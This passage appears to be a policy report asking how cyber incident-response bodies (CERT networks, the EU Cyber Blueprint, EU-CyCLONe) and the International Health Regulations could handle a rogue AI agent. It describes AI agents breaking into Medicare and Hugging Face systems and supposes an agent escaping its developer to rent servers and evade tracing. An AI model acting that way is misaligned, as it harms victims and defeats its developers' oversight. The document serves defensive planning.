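A 2016 directive created a network of national response teams in the European Union. Member states first used it to exchange information about an incident during WannaCry, according to the Council of the European Union's *Cybersecurity* (2017), a note to ministers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, set up a taskforce and used procedures it had already agreed with governments, according to its *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017). Spain's government response team produced a "vaccine", a small program that kept the worm from encrypting a computer. ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware Outburst* (2017) recommended it to everyone as an extra layer of protection.

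This work was useful, but it did not stop the worm, and the note to ministers credits an individual researcher with limiting the damage. The network helped mainly over the weekend, when national experts shared information and issued warnings, as the agency's director, Udo Helmbrecht, recalled in Euractiv's *EU cybersecurity agency seeks funds and power to police attacks*. He also said that it would be good to have staff available around the clock. This worm started on a Friday morning, but the next one could start outside working hours.

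The worm remained a threat. ENISA warned that the kill switch did not work on some office networks, because the worm ignored the settings those networks use to reach the internet. On Monday 15 May, a security company found a new version with a different domain name in its code and registered that domain too (Check Point Research, *WannaCry*, 2017). Unknown attackers tried to knock Hutchins's sinkhole offline, which would have let the worm spread again. In the first month, hospitals in several countries depended on the servers of Neino's small firm, which he says blocked more than 60 million infection attempts.

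### Why technical peers can move quickly

In both cases, the fast steps were those that someone already had the right to take. Anyone may register an unused domain name for a few dollars, and a registry may usually refuse a name on its own list. Neither step requires a minister's permission, and both are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. The slow steps needed the cooperation of people outside the group, above all the owners of millions of infected computers. This is why the volunteers fighting Conficker could block names around the world but could not get owners to patch their computers, even nearby.

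A narrow aim also helped the Conficker group cooperate. The group included antivirus companies that compete for customers, and it needed help from China's registry, which has close ties to the government. Members had expected China to be difficult, but they were asking only for certain domain names to be blocked, and China agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. When the group moved on to broader questions, such as who could use the sinkhole data or talk to the press, members quarrelled, and data sharing between China and the United States caused conflict.

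The same technical staff are much slower to warn political leaders. In the Medicare case, the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national response team, knew roughly four days before the Prime Minister's office did. A minister was told about WannaCry within four hours of the first alert, but by then hospitals were visibly failing. If an AI agent did little visible damage, technical staff would have no such prompt to pass on a warning.

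### Where the model breaks down

Response teams can advise but usually cannot compel. On 25 April, 17 days before WannaCry, the NHS's cyber team told hospitals to install Microsoft's patch. According to Smart, none of the 80 affected trusts had done so. The team had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it had no power to make them improve.

Such efforts can also run out of money and stamina. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had tried the same tactic against an earlier criminal network, Srizbi, by registering its domain names. After about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals took back control. The Conficker volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs, reported burnout within months. When The Rendon Group asked whether they could have handled two such threats at once, one said they would have found a way and another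 said there was "no chance". Piscitello concluded that volunteers need formal structures to support them but not replace them, because some people would leave a formal body for political or legal reasons.

FIRST can also lose members for political reasons. It is incorporated in the United States and must follow American law. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. National teams can still contact one another directly, and some surely do. But if an AI agent were running on servers in Moscow, responders elsewhere could not count on the shared lists and vetted contacts that make the system fast. The response to Conficker needed help from more than 100 countries, and a similar operation now would start with known gaps in that network.

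### Could response teams handle an AI agent?

Only some of the traces an agent leaves are familiar to response teams. The table lists what teams could share, based largely on the agents' behaviour in 2026.

| Trace | Who sees it first | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that relay the agent's traffic | Victims and network operators | Good if only the agent uses them; poor for public web tools, which honest people also need |
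| Accounts on outside services | The service, or the developer | Good until the agent opens another |
| Stolen passwords and keys | The victim, or the developer | Good, because the owner can cancel them and two companies can compare what they have |
| Hashes of programs the agent writes | Victims | Poor, because an agent can write a new program for each target |
| Messages the agents leave for one another | Whoever runs the site | Fair; they may reveal a common origin |
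| The agent's requests to its model, and the replies | Whoever runs the model | Best, because they can show its task and its other targets |

Stolen keys revealed the source of the Hugging Face attack, but only after OpenAI's investigators happened to come across them. If a response team had sent hashes of those keys to the large AI developers on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI could have searched its records for a match without seeing any keys it did not already hold. It might then have found its own agents several days sooner. Developers would have to agree to search at a stranger's request, which vetting is supposed to make easier.

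The last row of the table is the difficult one because national response teams have no general right to see a developer's model logs. There are also good reasons not to hand over all the logs, since those of a public service contain its customers' private conversations. A team could not have read them in time anyway, as OpenAI had to search billions of training and test runs to find the Medicare breach. It would be more practical for the team to send its indicators to the developer, which would run the search and report any matching account, what it was doing and whether it was still active. The team would have to take the developer's answer on trust. If someone were running a stolen or openly published model on their own machines, there might be no cooperative company to ask.

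The Conficker Working Group partly addressed the problem of trust between competitors by storing its sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, which the companies regarded as neutral, with agreements on who could use it. AI developers could do the same with traces of misbehaving agents. Members also said that the Conficker data was underused, so someone would have to be paid to analyze the traces.

Cyber agencies have started to prepare for AI incidents, mostly through guidance. CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon has had an AI security response team since 2023. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cyber incidents. That July, the White House's AI plan called for a centre where companies and government would share information about AI security threats. The October 2026 American guidance on rogue agents is also voluntary.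 None of these gives a response team the right to search a developer's logs.

Developers do not always share what they could. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The company had banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. But its public report contained no server addresses, domain names or hashes, and security researchers complained that they had nothing to search for. Anthropic may have passed such details on privately, but that would have helped only the organisations it knew about. Several people who fought Conficker told The Rendon Group that "you can't control who gets infected", having tried to keep information inside a trusted circle.

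## Who leads when a cyber crisis spreads across the European Union?

Nobody led the international response to WannaCry. The European Union has since written what is probably the most detailed plan anywhere for managing a cyber crisis in many countries at once. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), the current version, is known as the Cyber Blueprint. It sets out which bodies should share information, coordinate and brief ministers, but leaves each of the 27 member states in charge of its own response.

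The Blueprint replaced a 2017 version. The European Commission's proposal for it, *Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), described it as non-binding. The two networks at its centre have their basis in the NIS2 directive, which is binding, so governments must belong to them but cannot be forced to follow the Blueprint's steps.

A large-scale cybersecurity incident is one that causes more disruption than one member state can handle, or has a significant impact on at least two. A cyber crisis is a large-scale incident that stops the EU's internal market from working properly, or creates serious risks to public security and safety in several member states or the whole Union. The Blueprint does not appoint anyone to declare that an incident meets either definition.

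### Three levels

| Level | Who chairs | What activates it | What it produces | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: the network of national response teams | A chair chosen under the network's own rules | The network's own decision | Technical details and a combined report from the national teams | How its members share information and help one another |
| Operational: EU-CyCLONe | Normally the country that holds the Council presidency | The network's own decision, with advice from the response teams | Assessments of the impact, proposed measures, briefings for the Council | What to recommend |
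| Political: Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) | The Council presidency | The presidency's decision | Joint reports and roundtable meetings | A common political response |

Governments used the technical network during WannaCry. CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, also belongs to it. The teams share indicators, look for the cause and suggest technical remedies. If a member asks, the network can also help coordinate the response to an incident in that member's country, but it cannot give orders to national teams.

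The European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe) links the national authorities that manage cyber crises. Its members need to know how an attack is affecting hospitals and railways as well as which servers it comes from. NIS2 created the network to support the "coordinated management" of large-scale incidents (Prighter, *European cyber crisis liaison organisation network (EU-CyCLONe)*, 2025). The Commission is a full member when such an incident significantly affects services that NIS2 covers, or is likely to, and an observer otherwise. ENISA provides the network's secretariat and helps keep an up-to-date list of contacts in each country.

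IPCR is the Council's procedure for any major crisis, from epidemics to wars. The Council presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, consults the affected states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, then decides whether to activate it. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of 2026, when Lithuania takes over. The presidency can start with a web page where governments post what they know. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write joint reports. Officials can start this mode in consultation with the presidency. In full mode, the presidency calls roundtables of the governments and agencies concerned. If a member state invokes the solidarity clause in the EU treaties, which covers terrorist attacks and disasters, IPCR starts without a decision by the presidency.

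The Council can impose sanctions on foreign attackers and take other diplomatic measures. It has no power under IPCR to shut down a server.

### One attack, up the levels and back down

Suppose that attackers lock patient records in Portuguese hospitals and then, a few hours later, in Danish ones.

1. The Portuguese hospitals warn the authorities, and the national response team helps them. Portugal is in charge.
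2. The Portuguese team sends the attackers' server addresses to the other national teams, and the Danish team finds the same addresses in its own hospitals' records. Portugal and Denmark each run their own response.
3. The attack has now seriously affected two countries, so it meets the definition of a large-scale incident. The response teams advise EU-CyCLONe, which asks crisis managers in all 27 countries how badly the attack has hit them. It proposes that every country disconnect a piece of hospital software that the attackers are using.
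4. EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council. The Irish presidency activates IPCR in full and calls a roundtable, because disconnecting the software would delay operations and could harm patients. The presidency leads the discussion.
5. Governments that agree with the proposal use their own laws to have hospitals disconnect the software. Their response teams send out instructions and report the results to the network. A government that disagrees can leave the software running.

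The Blueprint makes the Council responsible for coordinating the political response at the fourth step. Until then, no EU body leads. The text calls for everyone to respond "in close coordination" and repeats that member states have primary responsibility. Even at the roundtable, the presidency can only chair a meeting of governments that keep their own powers.

The steps do not have to happen in this order. Each network decides "solely and independently" whether to activate, so response teams can block servers before ministers are involved. Governments can also ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that should deploy within 24 hours of a request. Measures that need political approval, such as disconnecting the hospital software, take longer.

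The last step is also a weak point, because one country that keeps the software running can undo the others' work. The presidency can deactivate IPCR, but the Blueprint does not make anyone responsible for declaring the cyber incident itself over.

### The public record

The Council has fully activated IPCR for the 2015 refugee crisis, Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but no full activation for a cyber incident is publicly known. For Covid-19, the presidency started information-sharing on 28 January 2020 and moved to full activation 34 days later, on 2 March. For Ukraine, it moved to full activation three days after the invasion began in 2022. The procedure can therefore be quick when the presidency sees that a crisis is urgent, but three days is still a long time for an incident that spreads within hours.

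The CrowdStrike outage disrupted several member states at once. An ENISA official told Euronews (2024) that the agency was in continuous contact with governments and would take action "if requested to do so". This was consistent with the rule that member states have primary responsibility for the response.

Outsiders know little about EU-CyCLONe's performance. NIS2 requires it to report on its work every 18 months, according to Prighter's *Cooperation at Union and international level*. EU-CyCLONe (2026) prepared its second report for a meeting of the Council's cyber working group on 16 February. The report's attached timeline might show how quickly the network has acted, but the Austrian parliament's register lists the report as LIMITE, a label for Council documents not meant for the public. ENISA's June 2026 exercise also tested the Blueprint, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026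 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026).

On 22 October the European Commission detected what its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" against its own systems. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) attributes it to an unknown person or group. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted around ten days and that CERT-EU identified the attackers' tool as ARTEX, a publicly available AI program.

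Deciding who leads was easy in this case because the Blueprint makes CERT-EU responsible for coordinating major incidents at EU institutions, and the Commission could switch off its own applications without asking any member state. No single body would be in charge if an attack hit 27 national health services.

### Where would an AI agent incident enter?

The Blueprint does not mention AI or the AI Office, although the Council adopted it ten months after the AI Act came into force. Much of it would still apply to an AI incident, because its definition of an incident covers any event that compromises data or computer services, whether or not anybody intended it. An AI agent that accidentally broke into a hospital's computer systems would qualify.

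The threshold for a large-scale incident is a bigger obstacle, because it depends on damage that has already spread. An agent that had escaped its developer and was quietly renting servers through ordinary accounts might not have compromised anything yet. Response teams could discuss it as a near miss, but it would not count as large-scale. It would, however, qualify for immediate escalation under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met the threshold either, since it had one main victim.

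Warnings about an agent could also arrive in two places. A hospital would tell its national authority or response team, while the developer would tell the AI Office. Under the Blueprint, everyone involved should pass information about a potential large-scale incident to the relevant networks. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could do this through the Commission's seat in EU-CyCLONe. But the Blueprint sets no deadline for passing on the warning, and national AI regulators have no seat in EU-CyCLONe.

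The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, could have connected the two systems, but it contains no joint crisis procedure for the AI Office and EU-CyCLONe. It does include useful preparations. It asks member states to check how well critical infrastructure is prepared, working through their cybersecurity cooperation group and, "as appropriate", with the board of national representatives set up under the AI Act. It also asks ENISA to explore how to get AI companies to share threat information. Finally, it calls for contingency measures in case a company or foreign government cuts off Europe's access to an advanced model, as the American order to Anthropic had done a month earlier.

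The AI Office has staff who could work with the response teams. Over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, and most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA's access to the most capable models is less certain. Anthropic offered it access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still negotiating the terms.

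### If the AI Office and the cyber bodies disagreed

Neither the Blueprint nor the action plan establishes who would prevail if national authorities and the AI Office disagreed. Suppose an AI agent is attacking hospitals in Spain and Italy using a model that runs on the model developer's servers. Both countries want the developer to shut off the model at once, but the AI Office wants it left running for another hour so the developer can trace the agent's copies.

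EU-CyCLONe could recommend a shutdown, but only the Commission can use the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, so the AI Office would probably decide what happened to the model. Spain and Italy could still block the agent's traffic or disconnect their hospitals, and the AI Office could not make them reconnect. This divided control may be good enough when the measures are independent, but here Spain's block might cut the connection the developer was using to trace the agent.

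The presidency could bring both sides to an IPCR roundtable but could not overrule either. A dispute inside the Commission would be easier to settle, because one commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both AI and cybersecurity.

### Are there too many bodies?

Supporters of the Blueprint argue that it makes a crowded system easier to use. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* praises it for clearly setting out who does what in each phase of a crisis. According to the text reproduced by EU Monitor, governments had asked for a revision that would "break silos" and rely first on existing structures. They adopted the Blueprint 102 days after the Commission proposed it, which ENISA's *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* calls record speed.

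Keeping command with member states also has practical advantages. Danish officials know which Danish hospitals can work on paper for a day, and they have the legal power to instruct them. A single EU commander would need the same knowledge and power. Governments would be unlikely to agree to that, since the EU treaties leave national security to them.

But the EU has many bodies and mechanisms for handling a crisis. The Blueprint's annex lists 15 EU-level bodies and networks and 16 crisis mechanisms, followed by more for individual sectors. Health alone has about a dozen, and the list for shipping includes the European Fisheries Control Agency. The annex lists no sectoral mechanism for digital infrastructure and IT services, whose machines an AI agent would be most likely to use. Most of these bodies would have no part in any one incident, so the totals make coordination look harder than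 it would be, but a duty officer would still have to know which of them to call.

Some basic tools were also still missing when governments adopted the plan. The Council of the European Union gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity, and set the end of 2027 as the date for agreeing on shared secure communication tools. Until the scale exists, Portugal and Denmark may describe the same attack in ways that are hard to compare.

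Other critics focus on the threshold for a large-scale incident. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger found that the number of operations against EU targets had fallen slightly while the number of victims had risen. Individual operations often stayed below the threshold but together strained the whole system. An AI agent that broke into one small company in each of twenty countries could also stay below that threshold and go unnoticed unless the national teams compared their records.

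The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), doubts that defenders can respond quickly enough. It cites industry research which found that intruders take a median of 72 minutes from first getting in to removing data. The Cybersecurity Reserve's 24-hour target is 20 times as long. ENISA describes an "Authority Gap" within individual organisations, where the boards that approve changes to computer systems cannot meet in time to stop an automated attack. Ministers in several capitals would take even longer. ENISA also warns that many simultaneous incidents could exceed what national authorities can manage, and urges governments to decide beforehand which incidents to handle first.

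The number of bodies is therefore only part of the problem. Response teams do not have to wait for the other levels, and merging a few committees would do little to speed up a decision that 27 governments each have to make. Governments could save more time by agreeing in advance to carry out certain EU-CyCLONe recommendations within an hour unless they object. Each country would keep its veto but would have to use it quickly.

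## What do the International Health Regulations show about warning and declaring an emergency?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are a treaty that requires governments to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could spread abroad. They bind 196 countries, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the lung disease SARS spread from China to more than two dozen countries. Unlike the EU's Cyber Blueprint, the regulations name one official who can declare an emergency, and their duty to warn applies far beyond Europe. Several emergencies since 2009 show how quickly the system works.

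### How a warning reaches WHO

Article 4 requires every country to have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all hours. WHO also keeps its own contact points on call. Governments must confirm their contact details every year, and WHO shares these details with all of them. A similar yearly check would have helped ICANN during Conficker.

The main deadlines come from the treaty text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

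| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National officials assess a report of an urgent event (Annex 1) | 48 hours |
| The country notifies WHO (Article 6) | 24 hours after the assessment |
| A country reports a risk outside its territory, shown by an imported or exported case (Article 9) | 24 hours after receiving the evidence |
| A country answers WHO's questions about an unofficial report (Article 10) | 24 hours |
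| WHO's Director-General and the affected country try to agree on whether there is an emergency (Article 12) | 48 hours |
| A country explains a major travel or trade restriction that WHO has not recommended (Article 43) | 48 hours after imposing it |
| WHO's emergency recommendations lapse unless renewed (Article 15) | 3 months |

A government could meet every deadline and still take five days. It could notify WHO 72 hours after the first report reached the capital, then spend two more days discussing whether there was an emergency. The five days don't include the time before anyone in the capital hears about the outbreak.

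Under Article 9, WHO can use reports from other sources, such as doctors and the press, without waiting for a government to report an event. Under Article 10, it must ask the country concerned whether those reports are true. If the country turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO should tell other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it. This gives governments a reason to report early, since WHO may find out anyway.

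Confidentiality gives governments another reason to report. Article 11 generally stops WHO from passing a country's notification on to other governments until one of several conditions holds, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread or evidence that the country can't contain the outbreak. A government can therefore report a suspicion without immediately alarming its trading partners, but its neighbours may hear nothing while WHO checks the report.

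The Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and when it is over. The treaty defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the final decision. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country.

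A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers. The treaty calls these "non-binding advice". WHO cannot close an airport, quarantine a patient or send a team into a country without its consent.

### Four questions about an outbreak

Annex 2 of the treaty is a flow chart that helps national officials decide whether to notify WHO. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events that might concern other countries, they answer four questions:

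1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If they answer yes to any two, the country must notify WHO.

On 5 May 2026, for example, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the eastern province of Ituri in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to a WHO outbreak notice (2026).

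The impact was serious, because deaths among health workers suggested the disease was spreading inside a hospital. The event was also unusual, because nobody knew the cause. Those two answers were enough to require notification. Officials could probably have answered yes to the third question too, since many people travel through Mongbwalu and Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan. The fourth was harder to answer before anyone had identified the disease.

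Ten days later, on 15 May, the laboratory in Kinshasa, the capital, identified it as Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. A provincial laboratory had tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test and found nothing, because that test cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus. An official who insisted on a diagnosis before reporting would have been wrongly reassured by those results. Annex 2 avoids this problem by treating an unknown cause as a reason to report.

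The formal procedure seems to have lagged behind events. In mid-May, WHO was still following up with the focal points in Congo and Uganda on "the official IHR notification", although it had known about the illness since 5 May. The delay did little harm, because WHO was already sending experts and supplies.

The same kind of test would have worked on OpenAI's email to Services Australia. An official would have answered no on serious harm, but yes on whether the event was unusual, because an AI agent had broken in, and yes on whether it had come from another country. With two yes answers, the official would have sent the warning up at once.

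A government can still evade these questions, because words such as "serious" and "significant" require judgement and it may have reasons to answer no. Governments using the chart will also report many events that turn out not to be serious, though a false alarm does little harm if WHO keeps it confidential.

### From warning to declaration

WHO has taken anywhere from a week to four and a half months to declare an emergency after the first warning.

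| Outbreak | First warning | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009: the United States reports two cases to WHO | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014: WHO announces cases in Guinea | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: WHO picks up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo) in Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026: WHO receives an alert | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

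H1N1 was the easiest case to recognise. Countries must always report a new influenza subtype, laboratories in the United States and Canada could identify this one, and the affected governments did not hide it. Even so, an expert committee that reviewed the response in 2011 concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

The delay over Ebola in 2014 is much harder to excuse. The virus had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013, and nearly 1,000 people had died by the time WHO declared an emergency. WHO had the information it needed, but internal emails that the Associated Press obtained showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June and worried about angering the affected countries.

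WHO first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from public sources, including a notice by Wuhan's health authorities and a post on ProMED, a mailing list about outbreaks. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, although the treaty allows only 24 hours for a first answer.

According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the committee met for four and a half hours on 22 January and just over three hours the next day. Its members had "divergent views", so it advised against declaring an emergency and suggested meeting again within days. China had 557 confirmed cases at that point. The committee met again on 30 January, when China had about 7,700 confirmed cases, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day.

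That increase, which was partly due to doctors testing more people, amounts to nearly four doublings in a week. At the rate the Code Red worm spread, the same growth would take two hours and twenty minutes, about half the length of the committee's first meeting.

Tedros could have declared an emergency on 22 January although the committee was divided, and he later became more willing to act without its support. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although the members had not reached agreement. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola before convening a committee, which WHO (2026) describes as a first. He consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda instead, citing the need for urgent action. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

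That declaration came two days after the laboratory result. The treaty has allowed this quicker route since 2005 if the affected countries agree. It would have been harder to use in January 2020 if China had objected, because the question goes to the committee when an affected country disagrees.

### Did the declarations change anything?

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, according to *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*, a May 2021 news report. But Helen Clark, the Panel's co-chair, doubted that the eight-day delay had decided the outcome. Given how little governments did afterwards, she said, "we might still have ended up in the same place".

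The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. An earlier report had found evidence of cases in several countries by the end of January, and said that any country with a likely case should have begun containment immediately, which had not happened (Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*). After the emergency declaration, many governments only monitored the situation until the virus was spreading in their own countries. A declaration can only save time if governments have already decided how they will respond to it.

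The Panel also blamed the rules in its *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms*, which says that some duties in the regulations are too imprecise and do too little to encourage early action. Sudhvir Singh, the analysis's lead author, argues that losing "even a few hours or days" can lead to deaths. The regulations have no deadline for calling a committee after a first warning, which helps explain how 138 days could pass in 2014.

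An expert committee that reviewed the regulations reported in the same month as the Panel and put more of the blame on how governments applied the rules. It found that many focal points had too little authority or status within their own governments. A focal point that can be reached at any hour may still need a minister's permission to send a warning.

### How long detection takes

In most outbreaks, the delay before the first warning is longer than the delay after it. Researchers who studied WHO-verified outbreaks found that the typical time between an outbreak's start and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The spread of the internet probably helped by making local news and doctors' posts much easier to find.

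In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and his colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start and tell the public health authorities within one day. Within another seven days, the authorities should have the first response in place, including an investigation, laboratory confirmation and treatment for patients. Splitting the time this way lets officials see which step went wrong.

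Researchers later applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers detected just over half of them within seven days and reported about seven in ten within a day of detection. Only about a quarter met all three parts of the target. Reporting was the most successful step, which suggests that people usually pass on a warning quickly once they know they have something to report.

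The 2026 Ebola outbreak missed the target. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, 11 days before the alert reached WHO. Laboratory confirmation took another ten days. WHO blamed the slow detection partly on health workers who did not suspect Ebola, since malaria and other common diseases cause similar early symptoms. (It described the whole gap as four weeks, but its dates show about three.)

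Reporting was much slower in the Medicare breach, where OpenAI took 29 days to warn the Australian government. OpenAI had to report its own mistake, unlike a nurse who reports a strange fever.

### Why governments hold back

A country that reports an outbreak can lose tourists and trade within days. South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Britain announced the next day that it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the United States and the EU announced restrictions the day after that. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

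This was not unusual. In 2009 several governments banned pork from Mexico and the United States, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states went beyond its advice on travel and other measures, according to the expert panel that reviewed its response.

Countries again restricted travel against WHO's advice in 2026. When WHO declared the emergency, it advised every country to keep its borders open and said that closures "have no basis in science" (WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). The United States announced entry restrictions the next day (CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas*). Jordan and Bahrain imposed entry bans a day after that, and Canada followed (Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026)). Uganda,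 one of the two affected countries, closed its border with Congo (PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo*).

The restrictions also had effects that no government had ordered. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe in Uganda because some countries would not admit crew members who had recently been there.

On 31 May Tedros urged governments to reconsider their travel restrictions, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*. Six weeks later, the United States went further and stopped its own citizens in Congo from flying home commercially until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country. The EU, by contrast, followed WHO's advice, even when the American government asked European countries to impose their own restrictions.

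WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, argued that travel bans disrupt supplies, weaken surveillance and discourage transparency, according to The Washington Times (2026). The effect on transparency matters most for early warning, because an official who expects a ban has a reason to wait for another test result before reporting an outbreak.

WHO's claim about the science is probably too strong. Studies of earlier outbreaks suggest that travel bans can delay a disease's arrival by days or weeks, although they seldom keep it out. A government may think the delay is worth the harm a ban causes, particularly when another country bears most of that harm. Compensating countries that report early might do more than repeatedly appealing for borders to reopen, but the regulations do not provide any compensation.

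The International Health Regulations also contain no penalty for ignoring WHO. Under Article 43, a restriction must not interfere with travel more than reasonable alternatives would, and the government that imposes it must send WHO its reasons. WHO can then ask it to reconsider. The 2011 review committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the regulations' most important structural weakness.

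### The 2024 amendments

Governments adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024, which took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest level of alert. A communicable disease qualifies if it meets the conditions for an ordinary emergency and four others. It must have spread widely or be at high risk of doing so, threaten to overwhelm health systems, threaten serious social or economic disruption, and require fast international action involving the whole of government and society.

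The 2026 Ebola outbreak was an early test of the new level. Tedros declared an ordinary emergency and found that the outbreak did not meet the conditions for the higher one, and the committee agreed. WHO assessed the risk as high in the region but low worldwide. Having two levels allowed it to call for urgent action without suggesting that another COVID-19 had begun, but did not prevent the travel bans.

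After the West African Ebola epidemic, and again after COVID-19, expert committees suggested adding a lower level of alert for events that were worrying but not yet emergencies. The negotiators considered an "early action alert" but dropped it. A lower level would have been more useful for early warning, because an all-or-nothing choice encourages a divided committee to wait.

Some of the smaller changes address failures of 2020. Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is what doctors in Wuhan found. Each country must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the treaty, which might give focal points more support inside their governments. The treaty does not specify how much power this authority must have.

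WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, as the German health ministry emphasises. The ministry also says the decisions do not affect national sovereignty. A few governments still rejected the amendments, mainly to keep control over health security, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries that considers the rejections misguided.

The United States was among those that rejected them, and it left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. Countries outside WHO can join the regulations by notifying their acceptance, so it is unclear whether even the older version still binds the United States. American and WHO officials can still call each other, but they can no longer assume they are working under the same rules.

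The amendments to the Regulations came into force more than five and a half years after the first reports from Wuhan. An AI treaty that took as long to correct would always be out of date, because in May 2026 AI developers were running models that had not existed a year earlier.

### Which parts would suit an AI incident?

A list of contact points that someone checks every year would work for AI incidents with almost no changes. It costs little and doesn't require governments to agree on what AI should be allowed to do. Annex 1 of the regulations also requires countries to maintain a direct link, at all hours, between the people handling an outbreak and senior officials who can quickly approve containment. Canberra lacked this kind of link during the Medicare breach.

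Simple triggers would also work for AI incidents, especially the rule that an unusual event with a risk of spreading is enough to require notification. An AI version would need different questions, and the fourth question might ask whether other countries are likely to block the developer's services. Officials could still answer the questions before they knew what had gone wrong or how much harm it would do.

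The power to ask questions may be even more valuable. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, an international body with powers like those in Article 10 could have asked the governments of the main AI-developing countries whether the agents belonged to a company on their territory. With a 24-hour deadline, the answer might have come on 17 July instead of 20 July. This assumes OpenAI could have searched its records in time and governments would respect the deadline better than China did in January 2020.

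It is less clear which government should report an AI incident. The main reporting duty under the IHR falls on the country where the outbreak is happening, but an agent may run in one country, belong to a developer in another and damage computers in a third. The rule on imported cases is a better model. Uganda confirmed a case imported from Congo on the same day that Congo confirmed its outbreak. Similarly, an affected authority could report an escaped agent without waiting for the home authority to admit the escape.

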